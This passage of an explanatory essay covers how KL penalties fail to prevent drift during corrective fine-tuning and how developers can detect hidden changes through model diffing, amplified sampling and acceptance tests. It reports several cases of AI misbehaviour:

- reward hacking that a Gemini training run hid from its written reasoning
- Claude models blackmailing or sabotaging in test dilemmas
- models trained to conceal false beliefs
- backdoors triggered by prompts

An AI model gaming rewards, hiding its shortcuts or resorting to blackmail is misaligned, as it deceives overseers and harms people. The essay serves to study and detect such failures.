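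These models exist mathematically, but training may not produce them. In the third row, training would have to find a response that the reference gives once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and reward and divergence may well both grow large instead. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A model trained this way can raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can reduce its divergence by giving up ordinary quality. They expect usefulness to end up near the reference level, but they argue this from a toy model and don't prove it.

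If the reward has light tails, the average reward can rise only a little when KL is small. For a normally distributed reward, it can rise by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations, or 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and usefulness are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, then the optimal model's usefulness grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Even then, only part of the rise in reward is a real improvement. That part is a quarter if both follow normal distributions and the error has three times the variance of usefulness.

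A reward with fixed limits rules out the catastrophe. Many corrections use rewards of 0 or 1, so Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average reward can rise. But limits can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones if its developer limited the reward.

### Why ordinary reward models still fail

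Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the score distributions for two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor guide to what a trained model writes.

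Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also used an automated search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama would almost never have produced it. Using that sequence in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme rewards may exist.

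Independent, light-tailed errors would have let quality keep rising in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so light tails don't explain why it fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of quality. They give an example in which usefulness follows a standard normal distribution and the reward has errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of usefulness, so the reward has no overall bias. But the most extreme rewards come mostly from large errors on these middling responses, and selecting for a high enough reward brings average usefulness back to where it started.

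This seems the more likely danger in a correction. A reward that checks whether the model contradicted a false claim might be accurate on clear answers but erratic on evasive ones. If some evasive answers receive very high scores, training will favour them, and this can happen without any rare or bizarre responses. The KL penalty then limits how often the model gives evasive answers, but it doesn't make good answers more likely than evasive ones.

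### A reference that rules too little out

So far we have assumed that the reference model is safe to return to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, question that assumption for references trained to predict what people write. Staying near such a model doesn't guarantee staying near what a trustworthy person would do, because the reference only approximates that person. The KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference can be small, and so can the one between the reference and the person, while the divergence between the tuned model and the person is large.

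Suppose a trusted adviser never reveals a client's password, but a model trained to imitate the adviser reveals it 2% of the time. The forward KL from adviser to imitator is only 0.02 nats. If further training produces a model that reveals the password 10% of the time, that model's reverse KL to the imitator is 0.08 nats, but its reverse KL to the adviser is infinite because the adviser never reveals the password.

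The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. If a careful imitator has never seen the adviser in some situation, it has little basis for ruling actions out, so it gives many of them some probability. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with short programs. For each explanation, there is another that fits the data so far equally well but predicts reward-seeking behaviour once some new kind of event occurs. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits of program, the imitator must give such switches a weight of at least 1 in 2²⁰. Adopting the behaviour then adds at most 20 · ln 2, or about 14 nats, to the KL divergence, however long the behaviour continues.

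More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Silence as a winning strategy

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training. In their task, the trained model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. They capped reverse KL from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token episode.

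The trained teacher learned to send empty messages. The student usually replied with nothing too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more of them. With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher used most of it early to start this pattern, and continuing added almost no further KL. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

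| GPT-3.5's preference for the better teacher | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher or original Mixtral | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20-nat teacher or original Mixtral | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 20-nat teacher or 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 82.3% |

With the same total KL budget, empty lines were about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones under the 10-nat limit, and more common under the 20-nat limit, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than the average per token.

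A KL limit of 10 nats lets a behaviour become certain if it started in 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers fall silent even that often in conversations like these, so they conclude that the trained model was further from people than from Mixtral. But they didn't count such conversations in the training data, and empty lines may be common in badly formatted transcripts. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it hadn't learned to earn as much reward. The experiment still shows that a limit of 10 nats can leave room for a simple and useless strategy.

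Unlike in this setting, the aim of corrective fine-tuning may be to keep the model as it was, in which case the original model is the right reference by definition, whether or not it resembles any person. The argument applies when a developer also relies on the anchor to rule out behavior that no sensible person would show, particularly on prompts unlike anything in the original training.

### An imitator that asks for help

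Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three models assign probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0% to the first and 70%, 80% and 100% to the second. The cautious reference gives the first action 0% and the second 70%. The remaining 30% is the probability that the system defers to a person.

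If the set includes an accurate model of the trusted person, the reference never gives an action more probability than that person would. The reverse KL from the reference is then at least as large as the reverse KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The reference gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so those actions stay impossible under the limit. The imitator also asks for help less and less often over time.

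Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues mention training several models and comparing them, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the set of models might leave out the explanation that matters. The method would also hold the model back from any good action that the trusted person wouldn't take.

In practice, a learned reference can also fail in the opposite way, by making the penalty too strong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference was a neural network fitted to expert movements. Away from the demonstrations, the network's predictions became more certain when they should have become less certain. The penalty's pull towards the reference is inversely proportional to the reference's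 variance, so a standard deviation ten times too small makes the pull a hundred times too strong. The penalty therefore held the robots close to poor predictions, which made training slow and unstable. The robots learned much better with a reference whose uncertainty grows away from the data. On unfamiliar prompts, the penalty can thus be too weak or too strong, depending on how well the reference's uncertainty reflects its lack of data.

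### Would another divergence work better?

Total variation distance, the largest change in any behaviour's rate, is easier to interpret than KL, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it is a worse safeguard. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfect. A limit of 5 percentage points lets a model take a reward-maximising action 5% of the time even if the reference never takes it, whereas any finite reverse-KL limit keeps that action's probability at zero.

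The chi-squared divergence is stricter about rare responses, because it depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref itself and not of its logarithm. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the chi-squared divergence is 25 in the first row, about 16,000 in the second and 250 million in the third, while KL shrinks towards zero. The chi-squared limit that Cho and colleagues gave for traits has a more general form, which explains the difference:

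rise in average reward ≤ √( chi-squared divergence · variance of the reward ),

with the variance taken over the reference model's responses. If that variance is finite, a small chi-squared divergence permits only a small rise in reward, even with heavy tails. With still heavier tails, the variance is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

A chi-squared penalty is also stricter about good changes. Raising a correct answer from 1% to 90% of responses gives a reverse KL of 3.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 80. A chi-squared penalty would therefore resist a correction most where the reference model was worst, even more than a KL penalty does. It also depends only on probabilities, so it wouldn't identify the evasive answers that a reward scores too highly.

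Another proposal, from Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024, is to penalize changes in how often the model reaches each state instead of changes in its actions, because similar actions can lead to very different situations. This could matter for a model that acts on the world, since one unusual command might delete a database. Kwa and colleagues reply that measuring KL on states doesn't remove the weakness they found, because a heavy-tailed reward still allows rare, extreme exploits that add little to the KL penalty.

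They also show that this failure can occur without a KL penalty. They considered keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors again bring average usefulness back to the reference level, provided the errors are independent of usefulness and have a sufficiently heavier tail than usefulness does. A different penalty may therefore reduce the damage, but a developer still needs a reward whose largest values come from good responses.

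### A fault that became harder to see

A wrong signal can also make a correction look successful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training signal acted on the model's written reasoning. Google was studying reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task as intended.

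Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run.

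If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone counting hacking terms would have concluded that the fault had shrunk by more than half. This case is about the training signal, so it isn't evidence for or against a KL anchor. A sycophancy correction could go wrong in the same way if its reward penalized phrases such as "you're right", because the model could drop those phrases and still tell the user to avoid the vitamins.

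## How can drift that the penalty does not show be found?

The KL divergence in a training log is an average over the training prompts, so it can be small despite a large change in rare behaviour or on a few prompts. A developer who still has both the reference model and the fine-tuned model can measure much more after training ends.

| Measurement | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| KL by prompt group | Drift confined to one subject or language |
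| Highest percentiles of KL | A few prompts with completely different answers |
| KL by token position | A decision reversed in the first words of a long answer |
| KL on prompts not used in training | Drift that the anchor prompts never covered |
| Behaviour rates on the same prompts | What changed, and whether it is harmful |
| Comparison of weights and internal activity | Changes that the test prompts don't bring out |
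| Further training without the penalty | Protection that lasts only as long as the anchor |

### Splitting up the divergence

For any prompt, the developer can generate a few responses, run both models over them, and compute the divergence at each token from the two models' probabilities. Suppose the developer does this for 1,000 new prompts, and the 970 in English average 0.01 nats while the 30 in Welsh average 1.5. The overall average is 0.055 nats, which looks harmless. If prompts in the same language vary little, even the 95th percentile is about 0.01, and only the 99th percentile or a breakdown by language reveals the drift.

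The responses should come from both models. If the corrected model has stopped giving some warning, only the original model's responses will contain it. The highest divergence in the sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and Li and colleagues proved that the average doesn't provide an upper bound either.

A high divergence shows where two models differ but not whether the difference matters. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used KL to compare two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They divided each token's KL by the sum of the two models' entropies, which picks out places where both models are confident but disagree. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at those places. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around equations.

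### Comparing answers to the same prompts

To find out what changed, someone has to score the responses. Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. If a share b of the prompts loses a behaviour and a share c gains it, its rate changes by c − b, with a standard error of

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

for n prompts. If only 10% of the answers differ between the models, about 110 questions can rule out a 5-point change, compared with about 540 for independent samples of a behaviour that occurs half the time.

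It helps to report the number of prompts that lose a behaviour separately from the number that gain it. If 8% lose it and 8% gain it, the overall rate stays the same even though 16% of the answers have changed. Some of those changes may be chance, because a model that samples its answers often gives different answers to the same prompt. Running the original model twice on the same prompts shows how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

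Scoring also requires the developer to know what to look for. Kempf and colleagues instead had a language model describe the differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, grouped these descriptions into hypotheses, and tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, one hypothesis was that it gave harmful advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but in those cases it identified the right model every time. The method also showed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

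It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing that assumption. Even on those, fewer than 7% of either model's responses showed it, and the two models did not differ significantly. The assumption did appear when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a system in which a language model writes its own prompts to compare two models. It can request up to five answers at a time from each model and has up to ten turns to follow up on anything suspicious. In tests with planted behaviours, such as replying in French to short prompts, the system was better at identifying the behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered it.

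This system also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender. It reported instead that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and, in safety-critical conversations, no longer mentioned being an AI. The researchers were looking for the trained behaviour, but someone checking a correction for collateral drift would want to know about these side effects.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a model fails only on prompts that meet a certain condition, and 1% of prompts meet it. A random test of 200 prompts will include none of them with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 0.1% of prompts meet the condition, that probability rises to about 82%. The test is also more likely to miss the failure if the model fails on only some of the prompts that meet the condition. If 1% of prompts meet it and the model fails on 30% of those, 200 prompts produce no failure 55% of the time.

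A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. With no failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper limit is 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no failures. Ten responses to each of 20 prompts don't count as 200 independent trials, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

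Finding a failure takes far fewer prompts if they all meet the condition under which it occurs. If the model fails on 30% of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in twenty is less than 1 in 1,000. The developer has to guess the condition, perhaps starting with prompts that resemble the correction data. But the failure rate on these targeted prompts doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure, so a random sample is still necessary.

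Another approach is to make rare behaviour more common before looking for it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, samples each token using

amplified logits = new logits + α · (new logits − old logits).

Amplified sampling exaggerates whatever training changed. It multiplies each token's new probability by (new/old)^α, where new and old are the token's probabilities after and before training, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In one test, a small Llama model was trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about leaving a husband, it gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 ordinary samples, and once in 30 with α at 0.3. A developer would need about 30,000 ordinary samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, but only 90 amplified ones.

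Amplification can also give early warning of drift. When an RLVR run was 5% complete, another small model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while its amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the run, the model complied in 1 of 100 attempts without amplification.

The method detects a behaviour but greatly overstates how often it occurs. The judge can also produce false positives. One of the six answers that Goodfire presents as harmful only advises the user to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

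### Many measurements, many false alarms

A developer who tests 100 behaviours at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by 100, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The developer can instead search freely for changes on one set of prompts, then test only the most worrying findings on another set.

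Kempf and colleagues did this with their hypotheses. For the two fine-tuned models, the average hypothesis identified the right model in more than 87% of the new cases where it applied. For the two Gemini releases, the average was 63% with the method described above and 72% with one based on internal features. Guessing would score 50%, so some of those hypotheses were probably false.

Comparing a model with itself measures false alarms. Google DeepMind tried its system on identical models and describes the false-positive rate as low. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used a stricter control while searching for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. For each model with a backdoor, they trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent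 detections were false.

The matching control for a correction would be a model trained on the same prompts with the original model's own answers. If the control drifts in the same way, the cause is the prompts or the training settings, and rewriting the correction examples won't help.

### Comparing the models internally

A change in behaviour is visible only if a prompt brings it out, so researchers also look for traces on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) ran two models on ordinary web text and counted how often each token was among the 100 whose logits rose most between the two models. One test model was a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The highest-ranked tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models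 favour recipes containing chocolate.

The choice of text mattered here too. Spanish or multilingual text revealed a belief about colour words, and school mathematics problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs, but a developer who saw only the word "chocolate" would find it much harder to work out what it meant.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies the same idea to internal activity. Kocher and colleagues found that this method became less effective when the fine-tuning data also contained ordinary text, as real training data often does. High hit rates on models trained only on narrow data may therefore overstate how well the method works in practice.

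An anchor can also weaken these comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that penalizing divergence on ordinary prompts made hidden behaviour harder to detect from outputs or activity. Their weight comparisons were mostly unaffected. The best one ranked a token that revealed the behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, although the researchers knew which words to look for. It therefore makes sense to compare the weights too after an anchored run. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates implanted behaviour by keeping only the dominant direction of each weight change.

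Other tools compare internal features, such as the one described in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which separates the features two models share from those only one of them has. A comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a few may matter, so researchers have to strengthen or suppress the candidates and see whether the output changes. In five runs, the tool found a feature for pro-government censorship every time and one for claims of American superiority four times. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, but it had tested the tool only on open models.

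OpenAI has studied internal comparison on a model that sometimes wrongly validates a user's beliefs, a fault close to the one in the vitamin example. In its tests on a misaligned model, features ranked by their estimated effect on the output could steer behaviour more often than features ranked by change in activity. A large internal change may therefore have little effect on behaviour.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a method for finding differences caused by narrow fine-tuning, reports no false positives, even when there was no real difference to find. But its comparison with other methods counts a failure to find any causal feature as a false positive, which most people would call a miss.

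### Passing the test without fixing the fault

A test becomes less informative once training targets it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well lowered its rate of misconduct in the original dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also included ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

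However, training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the fault was almost gone.

A dataset that looked quite different from the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best test result, which had taken 85 million tokens, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

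Training on documents about those principles, together with stories of AI systems behaving well, also generalized to new situations. It lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. These results are about the choice of training examples and aren't evidence about a KL anchor.

The evidence suggests that at least one test of a correction should differ from the training data in form, not only in wording. Varying details that shouldn't matter also helps, since Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

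### Training further without the penalty

Misbehaviour that an anchor has contained can return when training continues without the anchor, as happened with the bad medical advice. To check for this, the developer can set β to zero and briefly train one copy of the corrected model on the correction data and another on ordinary data of the kind customers might use. The developer repeats the behaviour tests at intervals during this training. If drift returns within a few steps, anyone who fine-tunes the model later will probably need the anchor too.

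### An acceptance check for the vitamin example

Suppose a developer has finished the sycophancy correction and must decide whether to release the model. The developer chooses the tests and margins before looking at any results.

The developer tests the model on 500 new prompts that each contain a false claim. To pass, the model must agree with at most 38 of the claims, which gives 95% confidence that its rate of agreement is below 10%. The prompts cover subjects that weren't in the training data, and some place the false claim in an email or a shared document instead of the user's question.

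Other behaviour must stay within 5 points of the original, as measured by the equivalence test that Elcock and colleagues used. The results in the table are invented. "Lost" is the share of prompts on which the behaviour disappeared, and "gained" is the share on which it appeared.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Before → after | Lost / gained | 90% interval for the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
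| Answers general questions correctly | 1,000 | 70% → 70% | 4% / 4% | −1.5 to +1.5 | Equivalent |
| Agrees when the user is right | 600 | 92% → 90% | 5% / 3% | −3.9 to −0.1 | Equivalent |
| Accepts a correction from a reliable source | 300 | 95% → 84% | 13% / 2% | −14.5 to −7.5 | Shifted |
| Uses a warm tone when the user is wrong | 500 | 50% → 37% | 25% / 12% | −17.4 to −8.6 | Shifted |
| Refuses harmful requests | 200 | 90% → 89% | 8% / 7% | −5.5 to +3.5 | Indeterminate |

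This model isn't ready for release, although its score on general questions hasn't changed. It ignores reliable sources more often, so the developer could add cases in which the source is right, either to the anchor prompts or to the rewarded examples. It loses about as much warmth as the ideal correction does with β at 0.5, so the developer has to change the reward or accept the colder tone. The result for refusals is unclear, but about 60 more prompts would settle it if the pattern stayed the same.

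Because every behaviour has to pass, the developer doesn't need a stricter threshold for each test. A model with even one true shift of 5 points or more will pass the whole check at most 5% of the time. But a model whose behaviours haven't changed can easily fail by chance. If ten behaviours each have an independent 90% chance of passing, all ten pass only 35% of the time, so the tests need plenty of prompts. Retraining until some version passes weakens the 5% guarantee, so the version the developer chooses needs another test on new prompts.

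To check for rare harm, the developer draws 3,000 medical questions at random and requires that none of the answers be dangerous, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers at 0.1%. Amplified sampling may find more candidates. A person reads these, and the developer compares their probabilities under the two models without amplification. Someone also reads the answers to the 20 new prompts with the highest divergence. Finally, the developer repeats the tests in the table after further training without the penalty.

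Even if a later version passes, much remains untested. The prompts may leave out some languages, long conversations, or tool use. The model could still give harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 medical questions, and harmful answers on other subjects could be more common. A customer might fine-tune the model on data unlike anything the developer tried. The behaviour tests also won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only after a trigger that none of the prompts contain.
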